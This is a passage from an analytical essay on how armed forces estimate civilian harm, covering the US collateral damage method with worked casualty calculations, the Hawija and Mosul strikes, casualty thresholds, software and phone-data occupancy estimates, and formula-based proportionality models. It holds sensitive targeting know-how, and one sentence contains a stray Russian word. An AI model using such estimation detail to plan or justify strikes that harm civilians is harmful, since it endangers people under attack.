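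The mission's conclusion is harder to defend than Human Rights Watch's. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also attributes awareness to a state, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew. A commander might have known that the list contained old entries without knowing of any risk at this address. It is also debatable whether a precise strike on one building that the attacker took for a military one counts as indiscriminate. A claim that the United States failed to verify the target avoids all these problems.

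The US government has said little in its defence except that its operations comply with the law. Its strongest argument would be that it made the efforts Article 57 requires and still misidentified the building. According to Air Force Times, the building had been part of a naval base that was still active less than 100 yards away. Striking Iran's navy early could help to protect shipping, and a long pause for checks might have meant losing the element of surprise. The officers relied on a specialist agency and could not see the 2019 note. The ICTY committee thought that a few failures do not necessarily make the precautions in a large campaign inadequate. The reports of bypassed warnings come from a handful of anonymous people, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

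This might well be enough to acquit an individual officer, but it is a weaker defence for the state. The committee allows for occasional failures on the assumption that there is an effective system for checking targets, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in the target database. The need for surprise is a reason to attack the base at once, but it is not a reason to include a building that nobody had checked.

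The US government's silence also hurts its case. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Similar silence counted against Eritrea in the Mekele case. If there were no warnings, or if someone checked the building and had good reason to think it was still military, the Pentagon's records should show it.

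## How do armed forces estimate civilian harm, and how good are the estimates?

Even when a target is lawful, planners have to predict how many civilians an attack would kill or injure so that they can compare weapons and judge proportionality. Armed forces call this collateral damage estimation. The best-documented version is American, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets it out in steps that a trained analyst can follow with or without software. Britain adapted its procedure from US models, according to the civilian-rights organisation Ceasefire (2026). The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

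### Lists, radii and fuses

Estimating civilian harm starts long before any strike. Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship, with the location and function of each. Analysts compare the area around a target with this list and with imagery that should be no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. Planners must assume that a school or clinic on a military base is civilian unless they have confirmed otherwise.

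According to a footnote, the 90-day rule does not set a standard for refreshing intelligence databases. Analysts can therefore have a recent image of a building but an old record of its use. If the rule still applied in 2026, whoever prepared the Minab strike should have had a recent image of the school.

The estimate has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually shrink the area. Level one uses a radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and level two allows only guided weapons. At level three, planners choose a particular warhead and fuse.

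At level four they normally delay the fuse so that the bomb bursts underground or inside the target. The main remaining danger is then that nearby buildings will collapse on the people inside, so the analyst considers how those buildings are built. If civilian places are still within the radius, the analyst goes to level five and estimates casualties.

A "low" estimate can still involve some danger. For the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The radius also allows for errors in where the bomb lands and where the target is. If 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of its coordinates 90 per cent of the time, the method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a combined error of 10 metres.

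Planners can reduce the danger in several ways besides delaying the fuse. An airburst spares nearby buildings but is worse for people outdoors. Most fragments fly forward, so a bomb that flies parallel to a row of houses is safer for the people inside than one that flies toward them. The 2009 version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required planners to state a direction of attack at level four, but the 2015 version made this optional for guided bombs. Planners can also move the aim point or take account of walls that would shield civilians.

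Sometimes the best precaution is to use a different weapon. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting a US convoy that came under fire in an Afghan town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the law and the rules of engagement allowed the pilots to drop 500-pound bombs on the firing positions, but the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings. The fire was doing little damage, so the pilots waited, and a gunship destroyed the positions 15 minutes later.

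### A worked example

Suppose planners want to use a guided bomb that bursts inside a house they suspect is a headquarters. An apartment block and a shop are partly within the level-four radius. For each building, the analyst multiplies the affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the number of people per 1,000 square feet and by a casualty factor.

The number of people comes from a density table that lists building types, with separate values for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. The table in the public instruction has no values, so the figures below are invented.

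| Building | Affected floor area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Estimated casualties, day / night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 3,600 | 2 / 4 | 1 | 7.2 / 14.4 |
| Shop | 1,000 | 8 / 0 | 0.25 | 2 / 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 10 / 15 |

These casualties include the injured as well as the dead. The analyst compares the totals with the civilian casualty threshold in the commander's rules of engagement. The US instruction calls this threshold the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. If the threshold is ten, the estimate is "low" by day, and the planners may attack only by day. If both totals were above ten, the estimate would be "high", and the defence secretary or the president would have to approve the strike unless they had delegated that power.

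Suppose displaced relatives have moved in and doubled the number of people in the apartment block. With the same bomb and buildings, the estimate rises to 17 by day and 29 by night, and the decision moves up to Washington. But if the analyst doesn't know about the relatives, the estimate on the form stays at 10.

Small differences in distance can matter as much. If the apartment block were just outside the inner half of the radius, its casualty factor would fall from 1 to 0.25 and the daytime estimate from ten to four, even though the real danger does not fall by three-quarters over a metre or two.

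The estimate also depends on how planners classify the target. If they believe only fighters use the house, they count nobody inside as a civilian casualty. If they know a family of six lives upstairs, they treat the house as having both military and civilian uses, and the daytime estimate rises to 16. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present a level-five estimate as a precise "casualty count".

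### Hawija

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding district. A US military summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), counted 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) puts the number of civilians killed at about 70, some of whom had fled there from other parts of the country. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which interviewed survivors, counts at least 85 in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

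The US Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* records that the CIA agreed with the choice of target but warned the planners of the risk to the residential area next to it. Afterwards, Central Command's chief of targets defended the estimate in an email, saying that the staff had spent hours on it. The Intercept (2022), which published the email, reports that the factory held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material.

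The staff may well have followed the procedure for the Hawija strike, and the US summary concluded that the strike was lawful. But the US method does not count secondary explosions, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. Commanders only have to keep the extra risk in mind. Six months after the strike, the Joint Chiefs reissued the instruction with lessons from the campaign against Islamic State but kept this exclusion.

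The exclusion is reasonable for explosives that nobody knows about, but much harder to justify for a bomb factory, which an attacker bombs because of the explosives inside. The planners could have roughly estimated how far the damage would reach. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive. If a bomb contains 200 kilograms of explosive and the factory holds 18,000, the factory has 90 times as much. If it all exploded at once, similar damage would reach about four and a half times as far and cover about 20 times the area. Planners who didn't know the quantity could have repeated the calculation for several possible amounts. Each estimate would have been imprecise, but more useful than leaving the explosives out.

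In January 2025 a Dutch commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, delivered its report, and the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) shared the findings with parliament the same day. The commission found that the Netherlands had known of the risks when its aircraft attacked. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, the commission also found that poor US intelligence and the Dutch military's inability to review it had played a major part. Both findings can be true because a state can know that a target is dangerous without knowing how dangerous. A state in that position can still ask its ally for more information or refuse to fly the mission. The ministry has since committed to involving legal and intelligence experts in approving every strike.

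The commission also found that the defence minister at the time, Jeanine Hennis, had repeatedly misinformed parliament. Less than two weeks after the bombing, she had received a US report that found it credible that up to 74 people had died, according to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija*. In March 2025 the Dutch cabinet responded by promising further reform, as Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes.

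The Dutch defence minister apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" on a visit to Iraq in January 2026, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. Inaccurate intelligence was only part of the problem, because an analyst following the standard method would have left the secondary explosion out of the estimate even with perfect intelligence about the factory.

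### People nobody saw and harm that comes later

In March 2017, US-led forces dropped a single guided bomb on a house in Mosul to kill two snipers. More than 100 civilians died. The official account, CENTCOM's *Executive Summary of Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation*, concludes that the weapon suited the target. The estimate of civilian harm was wrong because, according to a summary that ReliefWeb republished, neither the coalition nor the Iraqi forces knew that civilians were sheltering in the building or that Islamic State had put explosives there.

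The US method expressly leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as those driving past or walking down the street. Analysts should still count crowds they can foresee, like rush-hour traffic or spectators at a football match. They also assume the weapon will work as designed. The instruction requires no estimate for tank guns, or for aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres, although the law on precautions and proportionality still applies. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may give a spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded version of the method.

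The formula also counts only people near the explosion. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, describes how a loss of power stops water treatment, health care, refrigeration, telecommunications and banking. Suppose a bomb cuts a power line and a hospital patient dies four days later, when the generator runs out of fuel. Under the US method, the power line is protected as a civilian object, but the casualty formula does not count the patient's death.

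The US method already forecasts some indirect casualties. If a strike might release a toxic cloud or breach a dam, specialists model where the gas or water would go and add the expected casualties to the total. They could do something similar for a hospital or a pumping station whose power supply is well known, even though planners can reply that such deaths depend on repairs, spare generators and the enemy's choices, which they cannot forecast. Casualty counts will still leave out other losses, such as income. PAX and its partners interviewed 119 people affected by the Hawija bombing, and at least 108 of them had lost their source of income.

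A casualty threshold for individual strikes also does not account for harm that accumulates over many strikes. If a force estimates nine casualties for each of 200 strikes, the total is 1,800, yet no strike exceeds a threshold of ten. Earlier strikes can make later estimates wrong, because people who flee one district crowd into another. A force can detect both problems with little effort by adding up its estimates each week and updating its occupancy figures after each wave of displacement.

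### The record

The most quoted accuracy figures come from *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, a study by the US law professor Gregory McNeal that appeared in November 2011 (Opinio Juris, *Greg McNeal on Collateral Damage and Targeted Killing*, 2011). McNeal reported that less than 1 per cent of pre-planned operations that followed the estimation process caused collateral damage. When damage occurred, the cause was mistaken identification of the target in 70 per cent of cases and weapon malfunction in 22 per cent. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in only 8 per cent of cases.

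These figures are old and describe a period of unusually tight control, when the president or the defence secretary had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan that planners expected to cause even one civilian casualty. The figures show how often harm occurred, but not whether a strike expected to cause ten casualties caused three or thirty.

Misidentification is a particular problem for the method because analysts assume that the target has been correctly identified. An analyst who accepted the military label on the Minab school would have counted civilians in neighbouring buildings but not the pupils.

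The 1 per cent figure also depends on how hard anyone looked for casualties. Just Security cites an internal US review of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties, and aerial video had missed them in 19. The cases were not a random sample, so they give no basis for correcting McNeal's figure, but they show that a force relying on video will overrate its own accuracy.

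In March 2016, for example, a Dutch strike on a Mosul University building killed seven civilians. The United States had gathered the intelligence and estimated the harm seven weeks earlier, which was within the permitted time. By the time of the strike, the Islamic State members thought to be living there had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. Both militaries reviewed aerial video and found no sign of civilian deaths. Dutch investigators later visited the site and interviewed witnesses, and the Netherlands acknowledged the deaths in March 2026. US Central Command still classifies the allegation as "non-credible".

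Independent investigators have found much larger gaps. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample covers different strikes from McNeal's, so the two results can't be compared directly. In a review required by Congress, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in January 2022 that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm. RAND also found that the Pentagon's intelligence work concentrated on the enemy and gave too little attention to civilians.

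Britain has even less evidence about its own accuracy. Officials told Ceasefire that they were confident in their procedures and thought them stricter than those of many allies. But according to Just Security, the defence ministry has acknowledged that it has no procedure for tracking or investigating civilian harm, because it has seen no evidence of such harm. Without one, the ministry cannot check its estimates against the harm its attacks actually caused.

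### What software adds

Software would help more by improving the inputs to an estimate than by speeding up the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes by hand in the worked example. Palantir told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its AI tools can search photographs, videos, social media posts and reports from aid groups, which staff rarely have time to read during targeting. The tools can also flag people passing through an area, whom the standard method leaves out. A user confirms or rejects each detection before it counts. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, thinks software could also model how a weapon would damage vital infrastructure, given local building materials and terrain.

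Software can also make a weak estimate look more exact than it is. When US analysts use a computer to judge whether a wall would shield civilians, they need a tool that the Pentagon's munitions specialists have accredited, because ordinary line-of-sight programs may misrepresent how weapons behave. A program that estimates how many people are in a building needs at least as much testing, since doubling the number of people in the worked example nearly doubled the estimate of civilian harm.

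Israel's reported use of phone data shows how estimates can go wrong. Abraham's sources said the military had watched individual homes in earlier operations to see who was inside, but in Gaza it often relied on software instead. If the программа calculated that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, it counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. In December 2024 The New York Times also reported that officers often estimated the risk to civilians from phone use across a wide area. The IDF had told the Guardian that April that it uses several methods and kinds of intelligence to estimate civilian harm.

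An estimate of this kind can be right for a district but badly wrong for a building in it. Suppose half the residents of a district have left, and half of those who remain have no power to charge their phones. The software detects a quarter of the usual phones and estimates that a quarter of the people are still there. In the worked example, using that figure would cut the night-time estimate from 15 to four. But the people who stayed may have gathered in the strongest buildings. If the apartment block held twice its usual number, the correct input would have produced an estimate of 29.

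As with other detection software, using phone data as a reason to look again would be much safer than treating it as proof that a building is empty, especially during a power cut or where many residents are children. Before relying on the software, a force could test it by watching a sample of buildings and comparing the number of people seen with the number predicted.

### Raising or removing the threshold

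Accounts also agree that Israel sharply raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept in each strike, though they differ on the details. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the limit rose from one civilian to 15 for each senior Hamas member. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian casualties for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. According to The New York Times, an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

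Raising the threshold classifies more strikes as "low" without making any of them safer. In the worked example with the crowded apartment block, the daytime estimate was 17, so a senior official must review the strike if the threshold is ten, but a more junior officer can approve it if the threshold is 20. If software also underestimates occupancy, the higher threshold can remove senior review from the strikes that need it most. Whether the expected harm is excessive is a separate legal question.

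The United States, by contrast, removed the threshold from its military doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported. The Pentagon said its estimation process was rigorous and regularly updated. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. But a fixed number can harm civilians if officers treat it as an allowance. It works best when officers must refer any attack expected to exceed it to someone with more time and information, and any replacement has to ensure the same referral.

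### US policy now

The Pentagon began to rebuild its policy on civilian harm after reviews of a 2019 strike in Baghouz and the battle for Raqqa, both in Syria. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved an action plan in 2022. A 52-page instruction followed in December 2023, assigning duties from the top of the Pentagon down to the services and regional commands. Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) describes the instruction as covering both prevention and the response when civilians die.

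Much of that structure no longer exists. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025 that the Trump administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but needed Congress to change the law that requires it. In 2026 Just Security reported that Washington had removed many of the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, including some that gave intelligence staff current information on where civilians were. The same cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

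Some officers think the earlier restrictions went too far. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015. He also argued that limits designed for a few strikes a day would not suit a war with China, which might involve thousands of targets daily. This is a good argument for a faster procedure, but a weak one for cutting the staff who know where civilians are, because a force that wants to check more targets in less time needs more of that knowledge prepared in advance.

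The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 includes only those caused by US-operated weapons. Dutch aircraft dropped the bombs on Hawija and on the university building in Mosul. If an ally acting on US intelligence carried out a similar strike today, the US count would not include the casualties.

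## Can a program make the proportionality judgement?

A program can help predict how many civilians a strike will harm and what the strike will achieve. It can also compare the two, but only after someone has decided how much harm a given advantage justifies. The treaty gives no figure, so whoever supplies one makes the legal judgement, even if a program does the arithmetic.

### Two forecasts and a value judgement

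Predicting civilian harm is mostly a factual task, and armed forces already have procedures for it. A prediction may be badly wrong, but investigators can measure the error afterwards by counting the casualties. Someone still has to decide whether to count harms such as psychological injury or the loss of a home.

Military advantage is harder to predict. A program can estimate the chance that a bomb will destroy a headquarters, and perhaps how long the enemy will need to set up another. Systems that rate the military significance of enemy threats already exist, as Vestner notes. But the value of two days' disruption depends on the attacker's plans. It may be much greater if the attacker's troops are about to cross a river than if they will stay where they are for a month. The law also counts only "concrete and direct" advantage, so a lawyer may have to decide whether lower enemy morale qualifies.

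Deciding whether the harm is excessive is a different task from predicting it. Two officers can agree that a strike will kill six civilians and put a headquarters out of action for two days, yet disagree about whether six is too many, and counting the dead afterwards can't settle their disagreement. The US Law of War Manual, which Vestner quotes, says the comparison "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". The ICRC's commentary suggests an absolute limit on civilian losses, but critics reply that the treaty text compares harm with advantage and sets no such limit. The ICRC's 2016 expert meeting did little to clarify the matter.

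More capable software would not remove this difficulty. A language model might write a well-reasoned opinion on a strike that considers circumstances a numerical score leaves out. But its developers would have no agreed set of correct answers to test it against, and Article 57 would still require the people who plan or decide upon the attack to make the decision.

### Formulas and tables

Researchers have nevertheless tried to write the proportionality test as a formula. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) give each possible result of a strike two scores, one for military advantage and one for the wellbeing of civilians. The program multiplies each score by the probability of that result, then adds up the products for each type of score to get its expected value. It compares the two expected values using a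 "proportionality coefficient", the ratio that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm.

The paper gives no value for this coefficient. Zurek and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest part is the earlier step of assigning the scores. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. They suggest that a commander could assign the scores, engineers could write a formula for them, or a program could learn them from examples that people have scored. With a formula or a trained program, people still make the value judgement, but in advance and without seeing the target.

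The published formula also appears to contain a mistake. A strike passes if its advantage is no greater than the coefficient multiplied by the civilian score, which falls as harm rises. Read literally, the formula makes a strike more likely to fail if it gains a greater advantage for the same harm to civilians.

An earlier model gives a numerical weight to each kind of harm and advantage. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced it, along with open questions about explainability and the reasonable commander. According to Vestner, the model's list of advantages includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy, lower enemy morale and the preservation of the attacker's own forces. Adding an item to that list and giving it a weight are both legal choices.

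Other models use a table instead of a formula. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* rates injuries, deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and records whether the strike damages civilian objects. Rules drawn from experts label each of the 54 possible combinations proportional or disproportional. They label 34 combinations proportional when the injury rating counts only physical harm, and 30 when it also includes psychological harm.

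In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis trained a program by rewarding answers that matched the experts' rule and penalising those that did not. The program reached 100 per cent accuracy, but this measures only its agreement with the rule, not whether the rule is right. With psychological harm included, the program labelled 32 combinations proportional, while the other model labelled 30. The two papers describe the same inputs, so the models must give different verdicts on at least two combinations, even though each is correct by its own rules.

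A program can give a yes-or-no answer about proportionality or report degrees of it. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* presents a model of each kind. Degrees show whether a case is close, but someone still has to decide where each degree begins. Maathuis (2026) acknowledges that current tools often reduce proportionality to a fixed threshold or a simple trade-off.

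### Dorsey's argument against relying on numbers

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that the danger begins well before a program gives a result. Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help to protect civilians, but thinks they also encourage commanders to treat a legal and ethical judgement as a calculation and to pay most attention to whatever the software counts. An early casualty estimate can also become an anchor, a first figure from which people adjust too little when new information arrives. Eventually the commander may only be endorsing a result that the software has in effect already determined.

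Dorsey presents AI as the latest step in a long military trend towards relying on numbers. During the Vietnam War, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective but depended on subjective reports, and some of the data had been manipulated. Critics named the error of treating whatever is hard to measure as if it did not matter after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Later doctrine linked sensors, commanders and weapons to speed up decisions. After 2001, US forces attacked some people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. They also used casualty-estimation software nicknamed "Bugsplat" and set civilian casualty thresholds.

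This history shows that numbers can give false confidence, but it is weaker evidence that they make proportionality judgements worse. The village scores measured political control, and nobody knows how the same commanders would have decided without them. The incomplete estimate for the Hawija bombing is better evidence, but the remedy there was a more complete calculation.

Dorsey's other main argument is that proportionality is a last safeguard, which matters only if the attacker still expects civilian harm after taking constant care and every feasible precaution. If planners assess proportionality first, they ask whether a target is worth six civilian lives before asking how to avoid killing those people. A program that takes a finished plan and returns a proportionality judgement encourages this mistake.

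The structure of Article 57 supports this order, which Neuman also recommends. But planners cannot finish every precaution before they start weighing, because judging whether a precaution is feasible already involves weighing its drawbacks. New precautions may also become possible while they are weighing the attack. Dorsey allows for this by requiring planners to reconsider precautions throughout.

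*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that AI suits proportionality so well because both rest on cost-benefit analysis. On that view, lawyers had begun to treat the rule as a trade-off even without AI, so removing the software might not stop them from doing so.

### The case for explicit numbers

People who make this judgement without a formula disagree widely. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliably people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 US and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate. The experts disagreed with one another, and the Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than the American officers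 did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, had hoped that experts would help to find the coefficient linking military value to permitted deaths, but he concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

Zurek and colleagues left this same coefficient blank. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. If this disagreement also occurs in real operations, a family's safety may depend on which officer is on duty.

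The survey has limits, since officers answering a questionnaire have no staff, no live intelligence and no responsibility for the result. Their answers are also poor evidence of what their armies do in war. *Unreliable Protection* also found that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the factors that should matter. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* found that 331 legal experts took account of relevant facts when they judged targeted killings. Experts seem to recognise what makes a strike better or worse, but they disagree about the point at which it becomes unacceptable.

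Human weighing is also hard to inspect. Zurek and colleagues note that a commander can defend a decision by presenting the forecasts of harm and advantage and arguing that the balance was reasonable. The commander probably couldn't say how much weight each additional death received. A reader can see the weights in a written formula and find its mistakes, including the apparent one in Zurek and colleagues' formula. Anyone with Maathuis's table can see which verdicts change when psychological harm counts. If a commander forgets about psychological harm, there may be no record of the omission.

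Software might also find harm that a tired staff would miss. It could check whether a clinic depends on a power line near the target, or compare hundreds of combinations of weapon, hour and angle when the staff has time for three. The fair comparison is with real soldiers, who also make mistakes, and *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with them. Shany (2025) reports in *Programmed to Obey* that proponents of these weapons argue they could cause less civilian harm than weapons that people operate.

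Some lawyers, including Jensen (2020) in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, deny that the law requires a human judgement. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because they are not human. If these arguments justify letting a machine attack, they more easily justify using software that leaves the decision to a person.

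Vestner expects armies to rely more on calculation, and thinks AI will also make the law of targeting more mechanical and objective, because states will have to specify what they mean by words such as "doubt" and "excessive". In one of Vestner's examples, a state might require 80 per cent certainty before it treats a building as a military objective. Vestner thinks set levels of statistical certainty will probably replace the reasonable commander standard, and that people will come to reason in the same terms even when they decide for themselves.

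Using a program to judge proportionality would make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more lawful. Suppose some officers would refuse a strike that they expected to kill more than six civilians, while others would accept 20 deaths for the same military advantage. A program that allows up to 20 deaths removes the inconsistency by overriding the cautious officers. If developers instead train the program on the officers' past answers, it may reproduce the majority view without showing that anyone disagreed.

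Precise settings could still improve the law if states published them, because courts and other states could then object. But states have military reasons to keep them secret, and the thresholds reportedly used in Gaza became public through journalists. A secret setting also doesn't change the reasonable commander standard a court would apply.

### Two ways to strike a headquarters

Suppose planners have confirmed that a house is an enemy headquarters, and a program offers two plans. One is to drop a large bomb tonight, and the other is to drop a smaller bomb at noon tomorrow, when most of the neighbours are out. According to an unconfirmed report, 30 people shelter in an adjoining basement during the day.

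| | Large bomb tonight | Small bomb at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the headquarters | 90% | 60% |
| Possible civilian deaths | 4 (70% chance) or 14 (30% chance) | 1 (90% chance) or 31 (10% chance) |
| Average expected deaths | 7 | 4 |
| Average deaths divided by chance of success | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Basis for the estimate | Drone video from this evening | Five-week-old survey and one unconfirmed report |

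The program can summarise the harm accurately in several ways, and the ranking depends on which it uses. The noon strike looks better on the most likely number of deaths (one, against four at night) and on the average, but the night strike looks better on the worst case (14, against 31 at noon).

The verdict depends on the coefficient, even when the facts about the house and its neighbours stay the same. If the force accepts up to eight deaths for each headquarters it can expect to destroy, both strikes are "proportionate". If it accepts seven, only the noon strike passes, and if it accepts six, neither does.

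A technical setting can matter just as much. Zurek and colleagues' model counts only results with a reasonable chance of occurring, and someone must choose the cut-off. If engineers set it at 15 per cent, the program leaves out the people in the basement, and the average for the noon strike falls from four deaths to 0.9. If the true chance that people are sheltering there is 20 per cent, the average is seven, and the noon strike no longer passes even at eight deaths.

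A screen that labels both plans "proportionate" would hide all of this, along with the better option of finding out whether anyone is in the basement. Suppose a drone can watch the entrance all morning and reliably show whether people are inside, and the planners call off the noon strike if they are. The average number of deaths falls to 0.9, and the chance of destroying the headquarters that day falls only from 60 to 54 per cent.

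This supports Dorsey's point about order, because the precaution saves more lives than any choice between the two original plans. It also supports the case for using numbers, because the planners can see from the calculation that the basement accounts for 3.1 of the four expected deaths, and so know to look for precautions there.

If the enemy plans to attack at dawn and the headquarters will direct that attack, checking the basement may not be enough. Waiting until noon would be too late, so the planners must consider the night strike. If they can't find a safer way to carry it out, the commander has to decide whether four to 14 deaths would be excessive. Preventing an assault on a crowded town might justify them, but an hour's disruption before a reserve headquarters takes over probably would not. The program can help estimate which of these outcomes is more likely, but the commander has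 to make the judgement and be able to give reasons for it.

### What a recommendation must disclose

The treaty does not say what a recommendation must contain, but a reasonable commander must be reasonably well informed. A commander who sees only the word "proportionate" does not meet that standard. Staff can supply the missing facts separately, but if nobody does, the commander has no reasonable basis for relying on the program.

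The commander needs to know the range of possible harm and the chance of the worst results, as well as the average. The recommendation should also include an assessment of the evidence, because a 30 per cent risk based on this evening's video is better supported than a 10 per cent risk based on a rumour. Each important input therefore needs its own source and date. With only one date for the whole recommendation, the commander might not realise that it relies on a five-week-old survey as well as a recent photograph.

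The commander must also be able to see the assumptions. In the example, "success" means destroying a building, which may not stop the enemy from commanding its troops. The commander should know this, and should know about any cut-off that removes unlikely results. If the program uses a coefficient, the recommendation should show who chose it and whether a slightly different value would change the result.

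Effects that the program did not estimate need a separate list, because readers can mistake a missing estimate for an estimate of zero. The list might include harm to passers-by, explosions of stored munitions, power cuts and psychological harm. Developers can't list every unknown effect, but they know which categories they left out.

Finally, the commander needs to see the less harmful alternatives, including those the program rejected and why. The list should always include not striking, because military advantage is the difference between what happens with a strike and what happens without one. Zurek and colleagues allow for cases where no available attack meets both the legal tests and the commander's goals, but a commander may also decline an attack that passes every test.

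It would be safer for the program not to use the word "proportionate". A program that warns of excessive harm, like other software that can only delay or stop an attack, is easier to defend, provided that staff do not treat the absence of a warning as approval.

For the noon strike, an adequate recommendation could be quite short:

> The most likely outcome is one civilian death, but there is a 10 per cent chance of about 31 if people are sheltering in the adjoining basement. This risk is based on one unconfirmed report, and the occupancy survey is five weeks old. The chance of destroying the building is 60 per cent, but the enemy may have a reserve headquarters. The estimates do not cover passers-by, stored explosives, power cuts or psychological harm. One alternative is to watch the basement entrance and strike only if nobody is inside, which lowers the chance of success to 54 per cent.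 Another is to strike tonight, with four to 14 deaths expected. A third is not to strike, in which case the headquarters will probably keep operating.

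## How much time and independence does a human reviewer need?

Even a recommendation that includes its evidence and the gaps in it protects people only if someone has time to read it and a way to check it. When US and Israeli forces attacked Iran in 2026, they struck so many targets so quickly that critics doubted whether reviewers had time to read the recommendations or a way to check them.

### The pace in Iran

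US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times as many as they could process before they had Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Michael Kurilla, the retired general who formerly led Central Command, said the system he helped build could handle over 1,000 targets a day "with the capacity to do even more".

In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an environmental lawsuit threatened the power supply of Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot works within Maven, and the government was arguing that the military needed it. The government therefore had a reason to emphasize the software's contribution.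 The total is still credible, because Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reports that the US military had announced more than 2,000 targets in four days at the time. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000.

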